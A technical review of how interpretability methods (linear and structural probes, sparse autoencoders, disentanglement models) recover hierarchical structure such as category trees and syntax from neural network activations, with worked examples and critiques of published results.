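# How Well Interpretability Methods Recover Hierarchical Structure from Neural Networks

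## What it means to recover a hierarchy from a network

Interpretability research studies what a neural network represents internally and how it gets from input to output. Much of what networks represent is nested. For example, a corgi is a dog and a dog is an animal, a phrase sits inside a clause, and only things with tails have a tail length. Recovering such a hierarchy means working out, from the numbers the network computes, which of these properties it represents and how they are nested.

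Researchers try to recover hierarchies from networks with three families of methods: probes, sparse autoencoders and disentanglement methods. These families take different inputs and produce different outputs, and the papers that use them do not all mean the same thing by "hierarchy". A claim to have recovered one is therefore hard to judge without knowing which structure the researchers were looking for and which parts of it they found.

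### Activations and features

A neural network processes an input in layers. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer. This list is a vector called an activation, and it often has thousands of entries.

Reading the entries one by one does not get far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how a single entry often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore look for features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, and usually model them as directions in the space of activations. On this model an activation h is approximately a weighted sum,

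h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where each f is a fixed direction and each a is the strength of that feature in the current input. Projecting h onto f gives back roughly that strength, and adding a multiple of f to h should push the network's behaviour towards the concept.

If there are more features than entries in the vector, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and many different sets of strengths could add up to the same activation. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) remove this ambiguity by assuming that only a few of a very large number of features are active on any one input and that no strength is negative. If the directions are also sufficiently distinct, the activation determines the strengths. This account of real networks is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues report good support for it for some concepts and counterexamples for others,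 where the representation is nonlinear or multidimensional, and they treat it as a useful approximation.

### Three kinds of hierarchy

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, remark that the notions of hierarchy in their field sometimes have little in common except that they move beyond flat lists. The same is true across interpretability, where categories, sentence trees and nested factors are all called hierarchies.

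In a hierarchy of categories, the child implies the parent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption* (2024), define two features as a hierarchy if the parent fires every time the child fires. In their example, a feature for the word "short" implies a feature for "starts with S". *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a work on building knowledge bases, defines class A as a subclass of B if every instance of A is also an instance of B, and as a direct subclass if no other class lies between them. A class may have several direct parents (left-handed electric guitar players are guitarists and also left-handed people), so a category hierarchy need not be a tree. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes its links from WordNet, a lexical database with more than 100,000 classes. *Beyond Individual Facts* (2024) also studies part-whole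 relations, in which the child need not imply the parent. A wheel is part of a car, but a text about a wheel need not be about a car.

Trees over the words of a sentence differ from hierarchies of concepts. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) describes two kinds. A constituency tree groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, while a dependency tree links single words directly. In "the dog chased the cat", a dependency link joins "chased" to "dog", but it doesn't mean that one is a kind of the other. The nodes of a dependency tree are positions in one sentence, so each sentence has its own tree, whereas the link from dog to animal in a concept hierarchy holds for every input.

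A nested factor is a variable that exists only for some values of another variable. Ross and Doshi-Velez built Spaceshapes, a set of small synthetic images, to study nested factors. Every image has a horizontal position, a vertical position and a shape, which is a moon, a star or a ship. A moon also has a phase, a star has a sharpness to its shine, and a ship has an angle. Some ships have a jet, and only those ships have a jet length. Three continuous numbers therefore describe a moon, and four describe a ship with a jet. Having a jet length implies being a ship, but jet length is also a continuous quantity. A moon has no jet length, which is different from having a jet length of zero. Ross and Doshi-Velez are interested in medical uses, since some of the ways in which patients with diabetes differ are probably specific to one type or subtype of the disease.

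### An example with animals, dogs and cats

One small example of a category hierarchy can serve for all the methods. Suppose "animal" is present in 25% of a network's inputs. Dogs appear in 6% of inputs and cats in 4%, never together, and the other 15% mention an animal without saying which kind. Let v, r1 and r2 be mutually perpendicular unit vectors.

| Input | Share of inputs | Activation |
|---|---|---|
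| Animal of no stated kind | 15% | v |
| Dog | 6% | v + r1 |
| Cat | 4% | v + r2 |
| No animal | 75% | nothing along v, r1 or r2 |

The direction v represents "animal", and r1 represents what distinguishes dogs from other animals. Projecting an activation onto v gives 1 for every animal, and projecting it onto r1 gives 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier findings about real language models to describe the same form, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what makes a dog a corgi.

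"Animal" is distinct from "dog" and "cat" in this data because 15% of inputs are plain animals, in which v appears alone. If every animal in the data were a dog, v and r1 would always occur together, and two features that always co-occur cannot be disentangled, as Peng and colleagues point out. If the data held only dogs and cats, two directions, v + r1 and v + r2, would account for every activation without a parent.

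The example is idealised. Real activations carry many other features, whose strengths vary from input to input and whose directions overlap. Researchers often use idealised examples because they can check a method's results against a known answer. Chanin and colleagues use one with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, where the parent fires on 25% of inputs and its child on 5%, and only when the parent does.

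### Three families of methods

A probe is a small model trained on labelled activations to predict a chosen property of the input. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are weights and an offset fitted in training, and g converts the result into a prediction, such as the probability that the input mentions a dog. High accuracy on held-out inputs shows that the activation contains the property in a form the probe can read.

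A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few active units out of a large set. Its encoder computes a code z = ReLU(Eh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and its decoder computes the reconstruction ĥ = Dz + c. Each unit of the code is a latent, and there are usually several times as many latents as entries in h. The column of D that belongs to a latent is its decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

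‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the latents' activations and multiplies the total by λ, so that activity has a cost. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for these models, presents this as the basic form.

Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents active per input. They penalise the sum of activations instead because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the derivative of the count is zero almost everywhere and so can't guide training. Training could lower this penalty without switching any latents off, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate, so designers usually fix the decoder vectors at length 1. Other designs get their sparsity mainly by keeping only the k largest activations on each input, not from the penalty.

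Disentanglement methods learn a representation in which each dimension matches one underlying factor of variation, such as the position of an object in an image. They usually learn it directly from the data, so they look for a hierarchy in the data and don't need an existing network's activations. A common tool is the variational autoencoder, which compresses an input into a short vector of random variables and rebuilds the input from it. *CoLiDR* (2024) describes the best-known variants, including FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalize total correlation, a measure that is zero when the dimensions are statistically independent. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) finds no widely agreed definition of disentanglement: one view is that a change in one dimension should change only one factor, and another is that a change in one factor should change only one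 dimension.

### Nodes, edges, levels and use

A method may return the nodes of a hierarchy, its edges, its levels, or evidence that the network uses the hierarchy. In the animal example, the nodes are the features for "animal", "dog" and "cat", the edges link "dog" and "cat" to "animal", and the levels place "animal" above the other two. Levels carry less information than edges. If "animal" and "vehicle" share the upper level and "dog" and "truck" share the lower one, the levels alone don't determine which child belongs to which parent.

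In a sentence tree the nodes are the words, so a method only has to recover the edges. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, fits a linear map so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of edges between them in the tree. It then connects the words with the set of links that has the smallest total length. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) states that the result is an undirected tree without labels. It shows that "dog" and "chased" are neighbours, but not which depends on which or that "dog" is the subject. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) starts from this limitation and develops a polar probe that also predicts direction and label, which *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) then tests.

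Showing that a network uses the information a probe decodes requires an intervention. The probe may be reading information that later layers never use, or something that only correlates with the property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes decode and what affects the answer in image models that count objects. In middle layers, swapping the activations at the objects' positions between inputs changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those positions, but swapping the activations no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that for SAEs, too, neither good reconstruction nor an interpretable latent guarantees a causal role.

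Nesting makes such tests harder to interpret. Amnesic probing, for example, removes an activation's component along the probe's direction and measures whether the network's behaviour changes. In the animal example, removing v leaves r1 for a dog, r2 for a cat, and nothing to distinguish a plain animal from no animal. A later layer could still classify the dogs and cats as animals, because only animals ever have r1 or r2. Unchanged behaviour on dogs therefore wouldn't show that the network had been ignoring v. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that redundant representations can preserve behaviour after a removal, and a child feature is by definition redundant evidence for its parent.

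### Why the nodes do not give the edges

Suppose an SAE returned exactly the right features for the example. The result would be a list of latents, each with a decoder vector and a record of the inputs on which it fires. The list would not show which latents belong under which others. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard training imposes no hierarchy on the latents, so anyone who wants the edges has to infer them afterwards from the geometry of the decoder vectors or from the firing patterns.

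The geometry of decoder vectors is a weak guide to hierarchy. If the latent for dogs has decoder vector r1, its cosine similarity with the parent's vector v is 0, the same as for two unrelated features. If its decoder vector is v + r1, the similarity with v is about 0.71, but the dog latent also has a similarity of 0.5 with its sibling, a cat latent with vector v + r2. Similarity is also symmetric, so it cannot be used to identify which of two latents is the parent.

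The firing patterns of a parent and child are asymmetric. Activation coverage is the share of a candidate child's activations on which the candidate parent is also active. "Animal" covers 100% of dogs, while "dog" covers only 24% of animals. A common procedure accepts a pair as parent and child when coverage exceeds a threshold. This finds more distant ancestors as readily as parents, since "animal" covers corgis as completely as "dog" does, so a further step has to pick out the direct links.

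A more serious problem is that latents can have high coverage without sharing any meaning. Cao and colleagues examined a latent that fires mainly on expressions of time such as "weekdays" and "morning". Coverage assigned it three children, one of which fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the supposed parent was only faintly active. Another latent fired on 20% of tokens with no meaning they could identify, yet most of the interpretable, less frequent latents had perfect coverage under it. Independent firing would have produced coverage of about 20%, so the overlap was systematic, but it was not a hierarchy of concepts. They conclude that coverage is necessary for a parent-child link but not sufficient. Even the necessity holds only for the features themselves, because an SAE's parent latent can fail to fire on a child's inputs (a failure called absorption),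 and coverage then misses a genuine pair.

When the hierarchy consists of nested factors, even complete knowledge of the data may not determine its edges. In Spaceshapes, a moon's phase, a star's shine and a ship's angle could be merged into a single top-level variable whose effect depends on the shape, or each shape could have its own copy of the two position variables. These arrangements produce the same images. Ross and Doshi-Velez left the choice between them to future work and designed their main scores so that a method's choice among them doesn't lower its score.

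## How a tree can be laid out in activation space

The positions of feature vectors could encode a tree's edges, even though a list of features doesn't include them. Activation space is flat, so its distances obey Pythagoras' theorem, whereas the distance between two nodes in a tree is the number of edges on the path between them. A simple construction fits a tree into flat space exactly, and researchers have tested how closely language models' representations match it.

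### A perpendicular direction for every edge

We can lay out a tree by giving each edge its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and placing each node at the sum of the vectors on the path from the root to it. The animal example has this form, with the root at zero and v, r1 and r2 as the edge vectors. When we subtract one node from another, the vectors for edges that both paths share cancel, and the vector for each edge between the two nodes remains once, with a plus or minus sign. Because these remaining vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared distance between the two nodes equals the number of edges between them.

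The difference between dog and animal is r1, which has squared length 1. The difference between dog and cat is r1 − r2, which has squared length 2, the number of edges between them in the tree. The unsquared distance is only about 1.41.

No placement of the nodes makes every unsquared Euclidean distance equal the number of edges between them in the tree. The root, "dog" and "cat" are each one edge from "animal" and two edges from one another. Two points at distance 1 from a centre are 2 apart only if they lie on opposite sides of it, and three points can't all lie opposite one another. Squared distance, which the structural probe uses, avoids this problem.

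Giving every edge its own perpendicular direction takes one dimension per edge, so a tree of n nodes needs n − 1 dimensions. The activations of Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, have 2,048 entries, far fewer than the number of classes in WordNet. Directions that are only nearly perpendicular need far fewer dimensions, because the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. The cosine between two random unit vectors in 2,048 dimensions is typically about 0.02 in size. If the edges were random unit vectors, the squared distance between two nodes ten edges apart would be 10, with a typical error of about 0.3.

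Hyperbolic space can also save dimensions. The number of nodes in a tree can double with every level, but the volume within a given radius in flat space grows only as a power of the radius. In hyperbolic space, which is negatively curved, the volume grows exponentially, so a few dimensions can hold a large tree with little distortion of ordinary distances. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists word embeddings, sentence embeddings and modified language models that use hyperbolic space for this reason. Standard language models, however, compute with vectors in flat space.

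### Concept vectors in the final layer

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive a similar layout from requirements on what a concept vector should do. They work at the final layer, where the model converts its activation λ(x) for a text x into a probability for each possible next token y:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

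Here γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, which is the same in every context. Park and colleagues treat a category as a set of tokens. "Mammal" is a child of "animal" because every mammal word is also an animal word.

The model's behaviour doesn't determine the angles between these vectors. Applying an invertible matrix to the unembedding vectors and the inverse of its transpose to the activations can change the angles without changing any output probability. Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes. They estimate this inner product by whitening: they subtract the average unembedding vector, then rescale the space so that the vocabulary has equal variance in every direction.

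Adding the vector for "animal" to an activation should raise the probability of animal words without changing their probabilities relative to one another. If "dog" had a larger projection onto this vector than "cat", adding the vector would favour "dog" over "cat". Every animal word must therefore have the same projection, and all other words must share a lower one, which can be set to zero by choosing a suitable origin. The animal words' shared projection fixes the vector's length, so concept vectors can be added and subtracted.

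The vector for "dog" minus the vector for "animal" separates dogs from other animals. Moving along the "animal" vector must not change that contrast, so the difference is perpendicular to the "animal" vector, just as r1 is perpendicular to v. By the same reasoning, the step from animal to mammal is perpendicular to the step from mammal to dog.

The theorem guarantees less than the exact construction requires. The steps can have different lengths, and r1 need not be perpendicular to r2. Sibling categories need only form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If three categories lay on one line, moving along it could not raise the probability of the third without changing the ratio between the other two. A simplex can have uneven sides, so the distance between dog and cat need not match the number of edges between them in the tree.

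### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B and found similar results in LLaMA-3-8B. They took 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each class, they fitted a vector to 70% of the words, choosing a direction along which those words had nearly equal projections, and tested it on the other 30%. They scaled the projections so that the theory predicts 1 for members of the class and 0 for all other words. The held-out nouns scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored about 0.

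They also added the vector from "plant" to "animal". The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. Individual pairs of mammals and reptiles shifted, with a standard deviation of 1.22, but the shifts nearly cancelled out on average. At the final layer, the size of such a change depends only on the unembedding vectors and not on the context, so the experiment tests the model's output stage and doesn't show how earlier layers compute the category.

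Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the vector from parent to child was close to 0 with whitening, as predicted, but not without it. The whitening method applies only to the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of inner layers as an open question. Probes and SAEs usually work on inner layers with the ordinary inner product, where these results don't guarantee that the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent's vector.

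### The same geometry from made-up categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that these findings follow trivially from whitening and high dimension. They reran Park and colleagues' code on emotion words, on five nonsense categories filled with random objects, and on an unembedding matrix of random numbers, and saw similar perpendicular patterns or simplices each time. Joy and sadness also looked perpendicular, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

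Their argument is easiest to follow with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, where whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular. Suppose a, b and c are called "bleggs", and a is also a kind of blegg called a "lant". The blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. The blegg vector has an inner product of 1/3 with both the lant vector and itself, so it is perpendicular to the difference between them. These meaningless categories therefore satisfy the theorem. (The post uses the plain sum a + b + c as the blegg vector, which isn't perpendicular to the difference, but Park and colleagues' rule for lengths turns the sum into an average.) Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors perpendicular, but Golechha and colleagues expect the same result to hold approximately. Simplices are also easy to get, because a random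 vector in a high-dimensional space almost never lies inside the shape spanned by a few others.

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park objected that the emotions plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated one, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, so the two were neither perpendicular nor opposed. He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper adds several.

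One control replaces the true parent with a random class, and the cosine moves far from 0. This is weak evidence against the objection, because high-dimensional geometry alone would produce the same result. If a child and an unrelated parent are perpendicular and equally long, the vector from the parent to the child has a cosine of −0.71 with the parent.

A better baseline shuffles the vectors among the words. Shuffled classes still gave perpendicular differences because, as with the bleggs, the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Park and colleagues then estimated every class from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosines for the shuffled classes dropped to around −0.2, while those for the real classes stayed near 0. The result is therefore not wholly trivial, since words in a real class share enough of a direction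 that different samples give almost the same vector.

Passing this test does not show that the parent is a natural category. A made-up parent consisting of dogs, crystals and scientists also passes, just as the bleggs did, if its vector is the average of three perpendicular class vectors of equal length and the classes have equal numbers of words. It also survives resampling, because each of the three classes is coherent. Similarity between siblings is better evidence. Park and colleagues found that classes closer together in WordNet had vectors with higher cosines, and that siblings such as mammals and birds had a substantial cosine. After shuffling, parents and children remained similar because they shared words, but siblings became nearly perpendicular. The real siblings must therefore have something in common beyond belonging to the same parent set.

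### An explanation from word co-occurrence

Such a geometry could arise merely from which words appear together. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart begin with an observation about text: the closer two words are in WordNet, the more often they occur near each other relative to chance. They work out the consequences for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector. The inner product of two word2vec vectors is approximately

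Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur in the same window of text, and PᵢPⱼ is the probability if they were independent. Nava and Wyart assume that M depends only on the number of edges d between the words. For a small taxonomy of organisms they use the fitted curve 1.967·e^(−1.235d), in which each further edge cuts the value to about 29% of what it was.

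The taxonomy has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, then "flower" and "tree" under "plant" and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Swapping the two branches below any node leaves the distances in the tree unchanged. This symmetry restricts the principal components, the directions along which the words' vectors vary most. Each component can be chosen either to give all words at the same depth the same value, or to give opposite values to the two branches below one node and zero to all other words.

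With the fitted curve, the largest variance is about 3.5. It belongs to a component that is positive on every word and carries no information about branching. The split between plants and animals has a variance of about 2.7, and the splits between flower and tree and between bird and fish have 1.8 each. Coarse splits always come before fine ones in this model because the matrix that governs the split of a small subtree is a corner of the matrix for a larger subtree, and a corner's largest eigenvalue cannot exceed that of the whole matrix.

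Nava and Wyart then sampled 15-word subtrees from WordNet in which every word above the bottom level has two children. They used only words with a single sense in their list. The leading components of both word2vec and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better than they did with shuffled labels. In Gemma this held with and without whitening, so the coarse-to-fine order is less sensitive to whitening than perpendicularity is.

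They also ran Park and colleagues' test on vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. The difference between a child's vector and its parent's was again nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. Nothing in these vectors was designed to let a model steer between animals, so the pattern alone is not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. The theory doesn't cover learning in transformers, the networks behind current language models. It shows that co-occurrence alone can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Gemma.

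The co-occurrence model also predicts different distances than the perpendicular construction does. All its word vectors have the same length, and the squared distance between two of them levels off as the words get further apart in the tree. The table scales both layouts so that one edge has length 1.

| Edges between two words | Squared distance, perpendicular edges | Squared distance, co-occurrence model |
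|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.40 |

In the co-occurrence model, a method could use distance to distinguish neighbours from other words, but noise would easily hide the difference between words three edges apart and words four edges apart. Each vector also represents a single word, so "animal" is one point among the others, whereas Park and colleagues fit their vector for the class to all the animal words.

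### Concepts as overlapping regions

A tree gives each node a single parent, which doesn't suit categories such as left-handed guitarists. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a geometry that allows several parents. Each attribute, such as "has feathers" or "lays eggs", has a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if its projection exceeds the threshold. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Xiong's example defines a bird by flight, feathers and eggs, and an eagle by the same attributes plus hunting. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, so the region for eagles lies inside the region for birds. (The definition would leave out penguins.)

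Any two concepts then have a meet, the region where the attributes of both hold, and a join, the most specific concept that covers both. An ordering with these operations is a lattice. Any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces a lattice, even if its entries are random, so the existence of one isn't evidence about language models. To get that evidence, researchers have to check whether the table read from the model's vectors agrees with the facts.

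Xiong tests this on animals, plants, food, events and cognition from WordNet, and takes the results as support for the hypothesis. WordNet has no list of attributes, so OpenAI's language model GPT-4o chose them and labelled every object. Agreement with these labels is therefore partly agreement between two language models. The graded version of the theory also seems to conflict with the definitions. A meet should have every attribute that either concept has, but the graded version takes the smaller of the two concepts' scores on each attribute, which keeps only the attributes they share. The half-space picture is still a useful alternative to trees, but it needs attribute labels that are independent of a model.

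### Measuring tree-likeness directly

Yang and colleagues look for tree-like distances without choosing any concepts in advance. They take four points, split them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, and add the two distances within the pairs each time. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. For dog, cat, car and truck, with "animal" and "vehicle" under a common root, the sums are 4, 8 and 8 edges. Gromov hyperbolicity is half the gap between the two largest sums, so it is 0 for a perfect tree. Yang and colleagues divide it by the largest distance in the set.

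They applied it to ten open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts about mathematics, code, common sense and truthfulness. At each layer they sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens from a prompt. The final layer scored lower than the middle layers for every model and every type of prompt. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the median score fell from 0.996 to 0.549 on mathematics and from 0.995 to 0.676 on code. Model size made little difference, but specialisation did. The coding version of the same model scored 0.438 on code.

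The reported medians run from 0.31 to 0.996, a range that the formula as printed can't produce. Four points in flat space can score at most 0.293, which is the score for the corners of a square. Even for distances in a curved space, the triangle inequality caps the score at 0.5. The medians must therefore come from some other calculation, and the comparisons between layers are only as reliable as that unexplained scale.

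A low score would also be ambiguous. Points that are all equally far apart score exactly 0, because they fit a tree in which every point connects directly to one centre. Tokens in the final layer could therefore look more tree-like only because the distances between them are closer to equal. The points are also tokens within one prompt, so the measure reflects the structure of a sentence or program more than relations between categories, such as a dog being an animal.

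### When the parent is only a weak common component

Researchers designing a method can expect the words of a class, and of related classes, to share a component in the final layer. They can't assume that steps are perpendicular in inner layers, that steps between levels are equal, or that every parent has a strong direction of its own. Park and colleagues suggest describing activations by a parent vector plus the differences between parent and child, since the full vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap too much to separate cleanly. Some later SAE designs follow this idea. How well it works depends on how much of the activation the parent accounts for.

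Suppose there are ten kinds of animal, and the activation for each kind is c·v + r, where r is a unit vector perpendicular to v and to the r of every other kind. In the original example c is 1, and siblings have a cosine of 0.5. If c is 0.3, the cosine falls to 0.08. An autoencoder that ignored v would lose only 8% of the activation's squared length, so good reconstruction would be weak evidence that it had found the parent. Averaging the activations for all ten kinds wouldn't isolate v either, because the r vectors would still contribute more than half of the average's squared length.

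A probe could still recognise animals even if c were 0, because the projection onto the sum of the ten r vectors is 1 for every kind of animal and 0 for everything else. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network has a separate direction for "animal". Testing on randomly held-out words, as Park and colleagues did, doesn't show this either when the training set contains other words of the same kind.

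Leaving out a whole kind is a more informative test. A probe can be built by averaging nine of the ten activations. When c is 0.3, this probe outputs about 0.20 for each of those nine kinds, 0.09 for the tenth, and 0 for inputs without an animal. When c is 0, it also outputs 0 for the tenth kind. Inputs that mention an animal without saying which kind provide a second test, because a probe can detect them only through v.

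## Probes that read tree distance and depth

A structural probe predicts how many edges separate two words in a sentence's dependency tree. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) trained it on newspaper sentences that linguists had parsed. Other researchers have since used similar probes for hierarchies of word meanings and trees that a model has to reason about.

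### The structural probe

Let hᵢ be the activation for the i-th word of a sentence. The probe has a single matrix B, and its prediction for the distance between words i and j is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to bring this squared length, which can match edge counts exactly, closer to the true number of edges d(i, j). For a sentence of n words, the loss is

(1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

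with the sum running over all pairs of words. Dividing by n² stops long sentences, which have more pairs, from dominating the training. The language model itself stays fixed, and one matrix has to work for every sentence.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four edges away in the tree, while "chef" is one edge away. A successful B has to place "chef" close to "was" and "store" farther away.

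An algorithm then turns the predicted distances into a minimum spanning tree. It adds links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. The tree can be right even when every predicted distance is wrong. For example, if the probe predicts 1.3 for "dog" and "chased", 0.9 for "chased" and "cat", and 1.8 for "dog" and "cat", where the true distances are 1, 1 and 2, the algorithm keeps the two shortest links and recovers the correct tree. The usual score is the share of links in the true tree that also appear in the predicted tree, ignoring direction.

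Hewitt and Manning trained a separate depth probe to give these edges a direction. Its matrix B is trained so that the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² approximates the number of edges between word i and the root. When two words are linked, the one with the greater predicted depth depends on the other. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the root.

They tested both probes on ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, and on several baselines.

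| Representation | Correct edges | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors after an untrained random layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The chain gets almost half of the edges right because almost half of them join neighbouring words. The untrained layer is the most informative baseline, because it mixes information between words but has learned no language. ELMo's trained layer scores about 17 percentage points higher. ELMo and BERT-large activations have 1,024 entries per word, but the edge score stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 rows, so the probes needed only part of the activation.

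### Labels, rotations and curved space

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* explains that the polar probe still uses distance to determine whether two words are linked, but also uses the angle of the vector between them to identify the type of link, such as subject or object. Swapping the two words reverses this vector without changing its length, so the angle can also distinguish the head of a link from its dependent.

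Limisiewicz and Mareček's 2021 orthogonal probe splits the matrix into a rotation and a separate scale for each rotated dimension. Dimensions with a scale near zero contribute almost nothing to the distance, so it is easy to count how many dimensions the probe uses.

A hyperbolic probe measures the distance between projected words in hyperbolic space, with extra parameters for the curvature, centre and scale of that space. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that hyperbolic probes typically needed at least 6,000 training steps, compared with 1,500 for their flat-space probe, and were more sensitive to the choice of settings. A better score from a hyperbolic probe wouldn't show that the network uses curved space, because the probe supplies the curvature.

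### What the labels and the probe contribute

All these probes are trained on known trees. A minimum spanning tree algorithm produces a tree even from random distances, so its output is evidence of a hierarchy only if it matches a known tree. Researchers who don't know the hierarchy therefore can't train the probe or check its output. They could build a tree from the raw activations without training, but *Probing Syntax* includes this as a baseline and finds it far less accurate than a trained probe.

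A probe can fit any tree if there are few enough items. Suppose a network represents seven words as mutually perpendicular vectors, with no hierarchy among them. Because the vectors are perpendicular, a matrix B can map them to any seven points, including points that perfectly fit any chosen tree over the words. This is less of a problem for sentence trees, because one matrix has to fit thousands of them. But a category hierarchy is a single tree over a fixed vocabulary, so a good fit means little unless the test uses words left out of training.

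Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task replaces the real labels with random ones that stay the same for each word, so if "dog" gets the label "verb", it keeps that label in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the word and memorising its label. For dependency links, the control task randomly picks whether a given word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

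Hewitt and Liang compared several probes on ELMo's first layer. In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real labels.

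The results were less reassuring when probes had to find each word's head. A bilinear probe, which multiplies two words' activations through a matrix to score the link between them, got 89.0% of the real heads and 82.4% of the random ones. Its selectivity, the gap between these two accuracies, rose from 6.6 to 16.7 points with dropout, which randomly blanks out inputs during training. (The paper's text gives 16.7 as the value without dropout, which contradicts its table.) A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on random heads than on real ones.

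Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer's accuracy may be slightly higher because a probe can easily recognise individual words there.

Control tasks therefore give a good reason to prefer simple probes and a way to check them, but they address only one shortcut, memorising words. A selective probe could still rely on other cues that usually accompany a syntactic link, most obviously word order.

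### Word order and other surface cues

*Probing Syntax* trained structural and polar probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, then tested them on 80,000 generated sentences. Adding adverbs moves a subject away from its verb without changing the single edge between them, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A gap of three words lowered accuracy on this edge by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's, perhaps because learning edge types made it depend less on word order.

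The probes also became less accurate as nesting deepened, even at linking the innermost subject and verb, which are neighbours ("fox" and "protects" in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"). On these sentences, they did no better than raw activations. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", they tended to wrongly link the verb to the nearby noun, "cat". The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that the probes weren't simply picking out familiar word combinations.

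The average score also hides large differences between grammatical relations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* reports the score for each relation in five models. The probes were good at finding the auxiliary of a passive verb but poor at linking the verbs of two clauses, such as "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". These two relations are about equally common in the data, so frequency doesn't explain the gap.

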